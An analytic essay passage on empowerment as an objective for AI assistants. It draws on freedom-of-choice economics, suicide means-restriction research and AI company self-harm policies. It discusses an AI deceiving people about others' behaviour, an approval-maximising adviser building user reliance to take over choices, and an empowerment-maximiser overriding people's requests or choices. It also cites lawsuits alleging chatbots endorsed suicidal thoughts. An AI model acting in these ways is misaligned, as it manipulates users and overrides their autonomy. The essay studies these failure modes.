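People also need to be able to try again. Suppose someone has four buttons wired at random to four doors. If a wrong door does no harm, they can try the buttons in turn, and they find the right one after 2.5 presses on average and never need more than four. If the doors are one-way, like those in the switch board example, the first press is final and they have a one in four chance of getting the right door, even though the wiring gives them 2 bits in both cases.

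Feedback has to come soon enough for people to connect it with what they did, and the controls have to stay the same long enough for the lesson to be useful. A scrambled game controller meets these conditions, but a bank transfer to the wrong account, a vote for the wrong candidate or a pill that takes weeks to work may not.

An assistant can ask for confirmation before taking an irreversible action. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that will carry out one of two final orders for a person who presses the wrong button 10% of the time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, their formula gives the person a discounted chance of success of 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers the figure slightly, because it adds delay and another chance to slip. They point out that a robot maximising empowerment would have no reason to ask, since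 the measure doesn't account for people's mistakes. Their example concerns slips. Someone who misunderstands what the button does might be helped by a question that names the action, such as "Open the garden door?", but not by "Are you sure?"

### When the mistake is in the person's beliefs

The controls can also work exactly as labelled while the user is mistaken about what they do. Suppose someone believes that the left bottle holds painkillers and the right one holds sleeping pills, when the reverse is true. The contents of each bottle stay the same, but the person takes the wrong pills every time. The mathematics is the same as for crossed wires, because a person pursuing one goal gets the result meant for another.

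Telling this person the truth would raise their chance of success from 0 to 100%, but it wouldn't raise their empowerment. Their effective empowerment wouldn't rise either, because they would choose between the bottles as often as before. An assistant built to maximise either quantity would score no higher for correcting them.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, distinguish what a person expects from what will happen. Their robot predicts a person's behaviour from the person's expectations, then uses its own model of the world to calculate whether that behaviour would succeed. They also assume that people prepare for the worst thing the robot has not ruled out. Unlabelled buttons are therefore of little use to a person, even if the robot secretly plans to respond helpfully, so the robot has a reason to label its buttons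 and commit to what they do.

Modelling beliefs can also give a robot a reason to deceive. Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if doing so led to better results for everyone. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot believes about them.

*MindHelper* (2026) gives robots the task of correcting people's false beliefs only when those beliefs get in the way. In one example, a man looks for an apple in the wrong place. The robot stays silent until his mistake stops him from finding it, then fetches the apple from the refrigerator. To do this, the robot has to work out both what the man believes and what he wants.

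### Advice that takes over choices

People get many of their beliefs about what actions will do from advice, and an adviser can also influence what they do more directly. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a system that can only talk. In each round, the person does what the advice directs with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes with use:

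$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. The system's reward is the user's approval. Messages that build reliance are a little less useful, so they earn less approval now, but reliant users approve more of everything later.

In Oberman's smallest example, a person left alone always does a hard task they value, while the system advises an easy one they don't value. A reliance-building message lowers the system's approval by 0.1 units when sent and raises it by 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. For a message sent in the first round, the later gains total 0.097 in a 15-round conversation and 0.102 in a 16-round one, so they exceed the initial loss only if the conversation lasts at least 16 rounds. If the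 relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the formulas imply that the system builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice about 47% of the time.

Oberman's main result is that checking the system's influence once, at launch, doesn't limit how much control the person later loses, because the conversation changes that influence. An outside cap on reliance limits the damage to the person's future choices, and erasing the system's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance, but neither undoes harm that has already happened.

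The model covers only people who comply with the advice, not those who reason from it to a plan of their own, so it doesn't describe false beliefs directly. It also assumes that reliance increases approval, and its system maximises approval rather than empowerment. Oberman considers using empowerment to measure the loss but rejects it because it doesn't show what people can still achieve by their own standards.

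In the smallest example, suppose the outcome is which of the two tasks the person does. Their potential empowerment stays at 1 bit because both tasks remain available. Their effective empowerment starts at 0, when they always do the task they value. By the time they follow the advice 47% of the time, their effective empowerment has risen to almost 1 bit, but they do the task they value in only 53% of rounds.

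## Whether an option nobody wants adds anything

An assistant can also raise someone's empowerment by adding working, accurately labelled controls that the person will never use. Suppose it adds a fifth door to the four-door room, with a clear warning that it opens onto an empty lift shaft. The person reads the warning, believes it and never uses the door. By the log-count rule, their empowerment still rises from 2 bits to 2.32.

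Economists and philosophers were arguing about options nobody wants before anyone had defined empowerment. They wanted to measure freedom of choice, so they compared *option sets*, the lists of things a person can choose from, to decide which offers more freedom.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms:

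1. Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three axioms. Under that ranking, a set with more options always offers more freedom, and sets of the same size offer the same freedom. They called this principle "naive".

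*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) gives a short proof. Comparing a choice between tea and coffee with a choice between bleach and petrol shows how the proof works.

1. Tea alone and bleach alone offer the same freedom. Adding coffee to both keeps them equal, so {tea, coffee} equals {bleach, coffee}.
2. Coffee alone and petrol alone also offer the same freedom. Adding bleach to both shows that {bleach, coffee} equals {bleach, petrol}.
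3. So {tea, coffee} offers the same freedom as {bleach, petrol}.

Swaps like these work for sets of any size. A larger set also always ranks above a smaller one. By the second axiom, {tea, coffee} ranks above {tea}. Adding bleach to both sets shows that three options rank above two, and adding more options to both extends the result to larger sets.

When chance plays no part, empowerment ranks sets by their number of options, $N$, because $\log_2 N$ rises whenever $N$ does. The logarithm matters only when an assistant has to average. Suppose it can give someone four options for certain, or toss a coin to give them either one or eight. The coin toss gives an average of 4.5 options but only 1.5 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits for the certain four. The assistant would toss the coin to maximise the average number of options, but choose the certain four to maximise average empowerment.

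Foster weakened the axioms one at a time to see which one leads to counting. If a second option might add nothing, the only possible ranking besides counting treats all sets as equal. If removing a shared option may also change the ranking, freedom can rise with the number of options up to some limit and then stop. None of these rankings distinguishes tea from bleach, because the first axiom already excludes information about what the options are. Foster concludes that counting makes sense only when nobody can tell good options from bad ones.

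### Three excellent options and three dreadful ones

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to measuring freedom by counting options. In his example, retold by Foster, one person can choose among a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, while another has only a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting treats them as equally free, and the log-count rule gives each of them $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. Adding a fourth, dreadful option to the second person's set would put that person ahead, with 2 bits.

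Economists usually avoid this result by valuing a set of options only by its best option. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, found that rule too narrow as well. The rule implies that a consumer loses nothing if everything except the item they were going to buy disappears from the shops. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under the best-option rule, Jill is equally free whether she picks engineering from a wide range of good careers or has no other career open to her.

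A compromise is to count only the options a reasonable person might choose. The idea goes back to Jones and Sugden's *Evaluating choice* (1982), and Pattanaik and Xu developed it in *On Preference and Freedom* (1998). The lift shaft would then add nothing, while a second good career would add something even for someone who doesn't take it up.

This filter also requires deciding which options the reasonable person chooses from. If they must choose among the bad, the awful and the dismal option, different reasonable people may choose differently. All three options then pass the filter and still tie with the three excellent ones. If they can choose from all six, no reasonable person picks any of the three poor options, so the excellent set counts as three and the other as zero.

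Foster's own count handles the example differently. It includes an option, whether inside or outside the set, if the set contains something at least as good whatever preferences the person turns out to have. Suppose everyone prefers each excellent option to each dreadful one, but may rank the options within each group in any order.

| Option set | Number of options | Options someone might choose from this set | Foster's count |
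|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Bad, awful, dismal | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Great, terrific, wonderful | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Great, terrific, wonderful, dismal | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Foster's is the only one of the three counts that ranks one great option above three dreadful ones. But it requires a list of the preferences people might have. If the list contains a single preference, the count ranks sets by their best option. If it contains every possible preference, including those that put "dismal" first, the count is just the number of options.

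So counting options is the right method for someone who knows nothing about what people want. Foster reaches the same conclusion from a formula by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which averages the value of a person's best option over all the preferences they might have. Suppose people are equally likely to rank the six options in any order, and their favourite is worth 6 points, the next 5, and so on down to 1. Any one option is then worth 3.5 points on average, the better of any two 4.67, and the best of any three 5.25. The three dreadful options score as well as the three excellent ones because the calculation assumes people are just as likely to love them. For the same reason, skill coverage, the assumption behind the theorem linking effective empowerment to reward, made a shed full of fumes as good as a garden.

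### What people have reason to value

Sen counts only the ways of living that people, in Foster's wording, "value and have reason to value". By this test, a new option can be good in itself and still add nothing if the person does not value it. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, quotes Sen's example of a buyer who is offered one car and then also a similar car with a defective gearbox. The buyer could reasonably say that their opportunities are no better than before, though no worse either.

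Sen includes "reason to value" because people's wants can adapt to their circumstances. He describes a disabled person who can't move about freely but has become content. Sen would still count being able to leave the house as a gain for this person, because they have reason to value moving about even if they have stopped wanting it. An assistant that looked only at the person's wishes might conclude otherwise.

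The filter also takes more judgement to apply than the others. Sen accepts that weighing different abilities against each other requires value judgements. A designer who uses this filter can therefore overlook what an unusual user needs, as can one who uses a list of goals. Counting every option avoids that mistake but includes options nobody wants, such as the lift shaft.

### Why a new action can't lower the score

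Empowerment doesn't exclude options that nobody wants. If a person can choose from a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, and an assistant adds a new action $b$ without changing what the existing actions do, the addition can't lower the person's empowerment, even if they don't want $b$.

1. Every way of choosing among the old actions is still possible, because the person can give $b$ a probability of zero.
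2. Choosing in this way leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities as before, so it carries the same information.
3. The new maximum therefore covers all the old ways of choosing as well as some new ones, and it can't be smaller than the old maximum:

$$\max_{p \text{ on } \mathcal{A}\cup\{b\}} I(A;S)\;\ge\;\max_{p \text{ on } \mathcal{A}} I(A;S).$$

Over several steps the argument is the same, since the person can choose only sequences that leave out $b$.

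The new action may add nothing. If someone has two buttons that reliably open two different doors, adding a third button that opens one of those doors at random leaves their empowerment at 1 bit. Over a single step, one new action can add at most $\log_2(1 + 2^{-\mathfrak{E}})$ bits, where $\mathfrak{E}$ is the empowerment the person already has. It adds this much when it reliably leads to a future that none of the old actions could produce. The lift shaft meets that condition, so it adds 0.32 bits, the most that any fifth door could add to four.

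The proof depends on the maximum in the definition, so it doesn't cover effective empowerment. Effective empowerment drops to zero if someone who used to vary their route now always takes the new door. The drop is the same whether that door leads to a casino they regret visiting or to a garden they had always wanted to reach, so an assistant can't treat it as a sign that the new option is harmful.

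Step 1 assumes that ignoring an unwanted option does a person no harm. Economists have two well-known formulas for the value of a set of options, and only one makes this assumption.

### Options that are never best

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose an option set now and pick something from it later. Such people may prefer a larger set because they don't yet know what they will want. The value of a set $A$ can then take the form

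$$V(A) = \sum_k p_k \max_{x \in A} u_k(x),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the person will be in mood $k$, and $u_k(x)$ is how much they will value option $x$ in that mood.

In an example from Foster that fits the formula, Kamala likes dance scenes in films on some evenings and fight scenes on others, with equal probability.

| Film | Value in a dance mood | Value in a fight mood |
|---|---|---|
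| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |
| Some of each | 0 | 0 |

Each film on its own is worth 0 on average. A choice between the dance film and the fight film is worth $(5+3)/2 = 4$, because Kamala can pick whichever suits her mood. Adding the mixed film leaves the value at 4, since she would never pick it, but her empowerment over what she watches rises from 1 bit to 1.58 bits.

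In this formula an extra option never lowers the value of a set, and it raises the value only if it would be the best option in some mood. That result holds only if people know their mood before they choose. If Kamala has to book in the morning, all three films have the same average value, and a cautious person might book the mixed film because it can't turn out worse than 0. Foster credits Sen with this point about timing. So if people have to commit before they know what they want, an assistant shouldn't dismiss an option just because it is never anyone's favourite.

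### Options that tempt

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who decides in the morning where to have lunch. They would rather eat a vegetarian dish, but they know they will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. They may choose a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger off the menu. The formula for this person is

$$W(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] \;-\; \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

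Here $u$ is how good an option is when the person can commit to it in advance, and $v$ is how tempting it is at lunchtime. The person picks the option with the highest $u + v$. The cost of self-control is the $v$ of the most tempting option on the menu minus the $v$ of the option they pick.

Let the vegetarian dish $a$ have $u(a) = 5$ and $v(a) = 0$, and let the hamburger $b$ have $u(b) = 0$ and $v(b) = 3$. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth $5 + 0 - 0 = 5$. With both on the menu, $u + v$ is 5 for the vegetarian dish and 3 for the hamburger, so the person still eats the vegetarian dish. The menu is worth $5 - 3 = 2$, because resisting the hamburger subtracts 3. If the craving were twice as strong, with $v(b) = 6$, the person would eat the hamburger and the menu would be worth $6 - 6 = 0$.

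| Measure, with $v(b) = 3$ | Vegetarian dish only | Both on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Kreps's formula, with $u$ as the only mood | 5 | 5 |
| Gul and Pesendorfer's formula | 5 | 2 |

The person eats the same meal in both cases, so an assistant that watched only what they ate would see no difference. To find one, it would have to notice which restaurant they chose in the morning, or that some people pay to remove options from their own menus.

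In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person has the same preferences all day, so removing an unwanted temptation is a clear gain. Some older models instead describe a conflict between a morning self and a lunchtime self. In those models, removing the hamburger helps one self at the expense of the other, so the person isn't clearly better off. Gul and Pesendorfer also deliberately simplify by assuming that only the most tempting item on the menu matters, which means a second, equally tempting hamburger would do no further damage. They acknowledge that larger menus might in fact be harder to resist.

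### Other reasons to want fewer options

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982) that extra choice can make people worse off even when nothing tempts them. Choosing takes time and effort, and people may need information they don't have. A choice also makes people responsible for what follows. Before prenatal tests existed, nobody could blame parents for not knowing that their child would have a genetic condition. Once a test is available, not taking it is a choice, and other people can blame parents for that choice or pressure them to take the test.

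A defender of empowerment can reply that people are free to ignore new options. Ignoring an option may save them most of the effort of deciding, but they are still responsible for the choice, because ignoring an available test, for example, is a way of refusing it.

New options can also change how other people behave. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted. Suppose there are two parties, and an employer wants to sack everyone who votes for the second. With a secret ballot, the employer can't tell who did, so a worker can vote either way and keep their job. That gives two futures, or 1 bit. Now suppose workers can show their completed ballots, and the employer sacks anyone who doesn't show a vote for the first party. A worker now has three possible futures, or 1.58 bits: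 vote for the first party, show the ballot and keep their job; vote for the first party without showing the ballot and lose their job; or vote for the second party and lose their job.

The worker's empowerment has gone up, even though they have lost the future they may have wanted most, in which they vote for the second party and stay employed. The earlier proof doesn't cover this case, because the new option changed what an old action leads to. When that happens, empowerment may rise or fall.

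### The value of an option someone refuses

Some options matter to people because they refuse them. A prisoner on hunger strike doesn't want to eat but still wants to be able to, because if the guards stopped bringing food, the prisoner would simply be starving and the protest would be over.

The political philosopher Ian Carter defends a more general version of this thought in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things a person is free to do, partly because people don't know which of their options will turn out to matter, so it makes sense to want freedom in general. This is a good argument for keeping options that someone might come to want, but Kreps's formula already gives those some value. Carter's argument gives little reason to value an option like the lift shaft, which nobody is likely to want.

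Thomas Hurka, another philosopher, goes further, arguing from autonomy that even a clearly worse option makes a person's freedom of choice more valuable. Someone who picks one career out of ten has also decided against the other nine, so more of what happens is their own doing. On this view, Jill gains something from careers she would never take up. But while Jill might care about deciding whether to take up a tenth career, it is much harder to see how deciding not to step into a lift shaft would make anyone's life more their own.

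Gustafsson argues that believing freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake leads to a contradiction. He compares the options of buying insurance, going without it, and getting it free.

1. Being able to buy insurance or go without it offers better freedom of choice than having to buy it, because reasonable people disagree about which is preferable.
2. Adding free insurance to those two options doesn't make the person's freedom of choice worse.
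3. Any rational person would prefer free insurance to the other two options. So having all three offers no better freedom of choice than having to take the free insurance.
4. It follows that having to take free insurance offers better freedom of choice than having to buy it.
5. But a person who has to take free insurance and a person who has to buy it both have no choice at all, so neither can have better freedom of choice than the other.

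Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is often useful but isn't valuable for its own sake. Jones and Sugden had found a similar paradox in 1982. They explained it by saying that people use one phrase for two ideas: having options that would suit a range of reasonable preferences, and having significant choices to make. Gustafsson replies that the contradiction returns when someone asks how valuable a person's freedom of choice is overall, considering both ideas.

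Empowerment avoids the contradiction because step 3 doesn't hold for it. A person with all three options has 1.58 bits of empowerment and one who has to take the free insurance has 0, so the two inferior options do count. Step 5 doesn't hold under Kreps's formula, because free insurance on its own is worth more than insurance the person has to pay for. Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 has to count options that nobody wants or say that one person with no choice may have better freedom of choice than another.

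### The amount of freedom and its worth

Sen separated three questions that people often mix up in these debates: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom contributes to their well-being, and how it bears on what is good for society or right to do.

Carter and Sen disagree about how to measure how much freedom a person has. Carter counts options without judging them, so three dreadful options can give a person as much freedom as three excellent ones. Sen thinks a person's freedom depends partly on how good the options are. This disagreement needn't lead them to treat anyone differently, because Carter can agree that the person with the dreadful options is far worse off and needs help more.

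Kreps's formula and Gul and Pesendorfer's formula both measure what a set of options is worth to the person who will choose from it, not how much freedom it gives them. They differ on whether passing up an option can be a burden to that person. This is a psychological question, so evidence can help settle it, though the answer may vary from person to person.

Dworkin and Hurka disagree about value, specifically whether having to decide is a burden or part of leading one's own life. They could agree on exactly how many options a person has and how much effort the person spends choosing and still disagree about this, so a better measure of options would not settle the question.

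Someone who defends empowerment as a measure of the amount of freedom can therefore agree with Carter that the lift shaft counts. The mistake is using that amount as an assistant's objective, because the assistant then treats every increase as an improvement. If the person at lunch asked such an assistant to take the hamburger off the menu, it would have a reason to refuse, because doing so would lower the person's empowerment from 1 bit to 0.

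## Help that makes self-harm easier

An assistant does little harm by refusing to shorten a lunch menu, but the same calculation applies to far more dangerous options, including some that would kill the person who used them.

Suppose a person has four ordinary options in every period, each leading to a different future. An assistant can add a harmful fifth option that, if chosen, ends all the person's later choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes suicide as one of the clearest ways to permanently lose the ability to set goals.

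Over a single period, the fifth option works like the door onto the lift shaft and raises the person's empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32. An assistant that looks one period ahead therefore provides that option, no matter how likely the person is to use it.

### Counting the later periods

Counting later periods changes the answer, because someone who uses the fifth option has no empowerment afterwards. Let $p$ be the probability that the person uses it in any one period, and let each period count $\gamma$ times as much as the one before.

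1. Without the fifth option, every period is worth $\log_2 4$ bits, so the discounted total is $V_4 = \log_2 4/(1-\gamma)$.
2. With it, the current period is worth $\log_2 5$ bits, but the person reaches the next period with their choices intact only with probability $1-p$. The total satisfies $V_5 = \log_2 5 + \gamma(1-p)V_5$, which gives $V_5 = \log_2 5/(1-\gamma+\gamma p)$.
3. Supplying the option scores higher when $V_5 > V_4$. Rearranging, this happens when $p$ is below

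$$p^* = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{\log_2 5}{\log_2 4}-1\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, the person's total without the fifth option is 40 bits, and $p^*$ is about 0.85% per period. If they would use the option 0.5% of the time, supplying it raises the total to 42.4 bits. If they would use it 1% of the time, supplying it lowers the total to 39.0 bits, so the assistant withholds it.

| Discount per period, $\gamma$ | The assistant supplies the option if $p$ is below |
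|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.79% |
| 0.95 | 0.85% |
| 0.99 | 0.16% |
| 0.999 | 0.016% |

So a patient assistant is more careful than an impatient one, but whether it is careful enough depends on what these percentages mean for real people.

Let a period be a year. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or 0.009%, less than one-ninetieth of the 0.85% threshold. An assistant that relied on averages would supply the option to almost everybody. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, reviewed 90 follow-up studies of people who had harmed themselves and put the risk of suicide in the following year at between 0.5% and 2%. The threshold lies inside that range, so the assistant might supply the option even to someone who had just left hospital. The right $p$ is the risk once the person has the option,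 which could be well above the risk found in such studies.

A person exactly at the threshold would have about a 35% chance of using the option within 50 years.

The threshold also depends on how many other options the person has. With sixteen ordinary options and $\gamma = 0.95$, the assistant supplies the harmful option only if $p$ is below about 0.12%. With two, the limit rises to 3.1%. With one, the person has no empowerment to lose, and the assistant supplies the harmful option even if they are certain to use it. The assistant is least careful with people who have the fewest alternatives, such as someone isolated or confined to bed, and I can think of no reasonable rule that would do this.

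Effective empowerment handles this problem far better. An option adds nothing to this measure until the person uses it, and using the self-harm option removes all the effective empowerment that would have come later. If the person otherwise picks evenly among the four ordinary options, summing effective empowerment in the same way gives a threshold of roughly one in 400 billion.

None of these scores accounts for what the person wants. The probability $p$ is a forecast of behaviour, and it could be 1% both for someone in a crisis that will pass and for someone with a terminal illness who has thought about their decision for a year. The formula also leaves out the harm. The arithmetic is the same for a dying patient who stops treatment, because that also ends all later choice.

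Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to make a similar trade-off, weighing the temporary power a person gains from having something dangerous against the power they might lose later. They predict that the robot would provide it only if it believed the person would most probably not use it for self-harm. They explicitly present this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, so they give no figure for how high that probability must be. Their robot measures power by the goals people can reach, so the 0.85% threshold does not predict its behavior.

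### An assistant that never lets anyone stop

Above the threshold, the assistant makes the opposite mistake. If the person is certain to use the fifth option in this period, the total is 2.32 bits when the option is available and 40 bits when it is not. The assistant gains almost 38 bits by keeping the option away from them, however long they have considered it and whatever their reasons.

People argued about this case at length when Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) appeared on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish. Cannell argued that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values, because more options help with most goals. The essay extends this familiar idea to the very long term, where Cannell thought the best plans for very different aims look much alike.

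A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what such an AI would do if she decided she had had enough and wanted to die after 500 years of proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn. Cannell replied that an AI optimising only for her empowerment "would not want you to ever give up", though by then it might have made her so powerful that its preferences no longer mattered. An AI empowering humanity as a whole might also accept some suicides, because they would hardly lower total empowerment.

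JenniferRM answered that having to overpower or negotiate with the AI to get something she might validly want would already be a failure. She added that the problem isn't confined to death, because the AI would also object to anything that lowered her empowerment slightly. Cannell replied that the AI would also want to give her power over itself, so she wouldn't have to negotiate. This helps only if the AI values her power over it more than the power she would lose by using it, which it doesn't in the horizon model.

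Stephen Zhao almost started a research project on human empowerment but dropped it, partly because of this objection. Zhao's examples were less extreme: tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean, and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. People sometimes want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, including the loss of other options. Zhao also pointed to the Lunar Lander copilot that hovered instead of landing, and concluded that maximising human empowerment is not safe.

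Cannell gave a good answer to the copilot example. Hovering is best only over a short horizon, and a pilot with limited fuel and years of life after the mission keeps more options by landing. But a longer horizon doesn't help when a choice really does end or permanently reduce a person's options. Zhao also noted that an AI that looks too far ahead would always have people save their money and never spend it.

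Cannell claimed that preventing suicide is the right answer, so empowerment passes this test. Cannell's most persuasive argument concerns Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a small brain tumour that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would want someone to prevent this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. Cannell also argued that most people don't want others to kill themselves, and that people who could foresee more of the future would care more about it.

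Bob's case is a good reason to treat a person's suffering before taking their wish to die as final. But the argument relies on what Bob wanted before the tumour and would want after a cure, and empowerment doesn't measure either. It also works only if there is a cure. Another commenter pointed out that euthanasia is legal in several countries, where many people consider it the right choice in some situations. Cannell himself conceded, when presenting a later formula, that the match between empowerment and values clearly fails for suicidal agents.

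For shorter-term conflicts, Cannell proposed combining long-term empowerment with learned human values over the short term, which explains the "almost" in the title. This would let people spend money on a good dinner, but it wouldn't help with permanent choices, because their downsides all fall in the long term, where the AI would still aim for empowerment. Cannell also acknowledged that an AI empowering a fixed group of people might try to stop them having children.

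### What happens when a means is harder to reach

If people who attempt suicide had a settled wish to die, making one method harder to access would mostly lead them to wait or find another. Researchers have tested this by studying whole populations before and after such a change.

The criminologists Clarke and Mayhew (1988) studied suicide in England and Wales during a period when suppliers replaced a household product that had been a common means. Between 1963 and 1975, the number of suicides a year fell about 35%, from 5,714 to 3,693, while suicide increased in most other European countries. Some people turned to other means, but far too few to offset the decline. Because the study covered a single country and the change was gradual, other causes could have contributed.

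Lubin and colleagues (2010) found that the suicide rate in the age group they studied fell by 40% after the Israeli army stopped soldiers from taking one common means of suicide home at weekends. Most of the drop came at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly. If soldiers had only been postponing what they had already decided to do, weekday deaths should have risen.

Other results are less clear. Sinyor and Levitt (2010) found that closing off one site in Toronto ended deaths there but didn't lower the city's total for comparable deaths over the next four years. With eleven years of data, Sinyor and colleagues (2017) found a decline in that total and no matching rise by other means. A restriction can take years to show an effect, and small numbers of deaths make the effect hard to detect.

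Long-term follow-up studies of individuals support the same conclusion. Seiden (1978), in *Where Are They Now?*, traced 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide at one site in California between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. In the review by Owens and colleagues, more than 5% of people who had harmed themselves had died by suicide after nine years. That is a very high risk compared with the general population, but most of them had not died by suicide.

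These studies can't show what the people who died would have wanted later. Those who survive or are stopped may differ from them, and the people Seiden studied had also received attention from the police and often from doctors. Still, the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that someone who would use an option in a crisis has a settled wish for it. It also reveals a flaw in the horizon model, in which $p$ is a fixed fact about the person, because $p$ depends partly on which options are available.

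### Paying to have fewer options

People sometimes give up options deliberately, as Gul and Pesendorfer's diner does by choosing a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers. Economists have offered people *commitment devices*, arrangements that restrict what they can do later, to find out how many want them.

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their money away until they reached a date or savings target they had picked. Although the account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, 202 people (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group.

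Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, ran a similar trial with 2,000 smokers, also in the Philippines. They offered some of the smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months before taking a nicotine test. Anyone who failed lost the money to charity. Only 11% of those offered the account signed up, but the group as a whole was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group. The difference was still there in a surprise test at twelve months.

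An assistant that looked one step ahead would advise against both contracts, because each takes away an option the client would otherwise have. If it looked further ahead, it might well recommend them, since savings and health give people more options later. Similarly, a fence at the top of the stairs can raise a child's long-run empowerment by preventing a disabling fall. So these trials don't refute the case for long-run empowerment.

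When the bank offered the account, 202 people accepted and 508 declined. An empowerment calculation leaves out this difference in what people want. If two clients had the same finances and habits, it would recommend the account to both or to neither, even if only one wanted it.

People can also misjudge which restrictions will help them. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) offered savers in the Philippines a contract that required regular deposits and imposed a penalty for missing them. Average savings rose, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted. An assistant should therefore take a request for fewer options seriously without assuming the person has chosen the right restriction.

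An assistant also can't rely on people's approval at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed feedback from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. This might be a weakness of short-term ratings, or it might reflect a real wish to let someone else decide, and the ratings alone can't show which.

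### The rules companies have written

AI companies set specific rules about self-harm rather than relying on a general measure of control. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its products to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm. In a September 2025 statement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should not, by default, give anyone instructions for suicide, but that it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. He said it should refuse to discuss suicide with a teenager, even for fiction. If a teenager seemed to be at risk, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, or the authorities if the danger was immediate.

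Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. Under it, when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. But when someone's life is at risk, Claude should always point them to emergency services or basic safety information, even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services. One such service in the United States is the 988 Lifeline, which anyone can call or text.

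For information about means, these rules in effect set $p^*$ at zero. Averages would have been a poor guide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is well below 0.85%, but it amounted to about 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users.

A written rule doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it, and families have sued over what they say chatbots did. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. The company, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026). By then, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its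 chatbots. The company has since gone bankrupt, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

The largest group of cases concerns ChatGPT, and a California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so rules for teenagers alone would not have covered the three adults.

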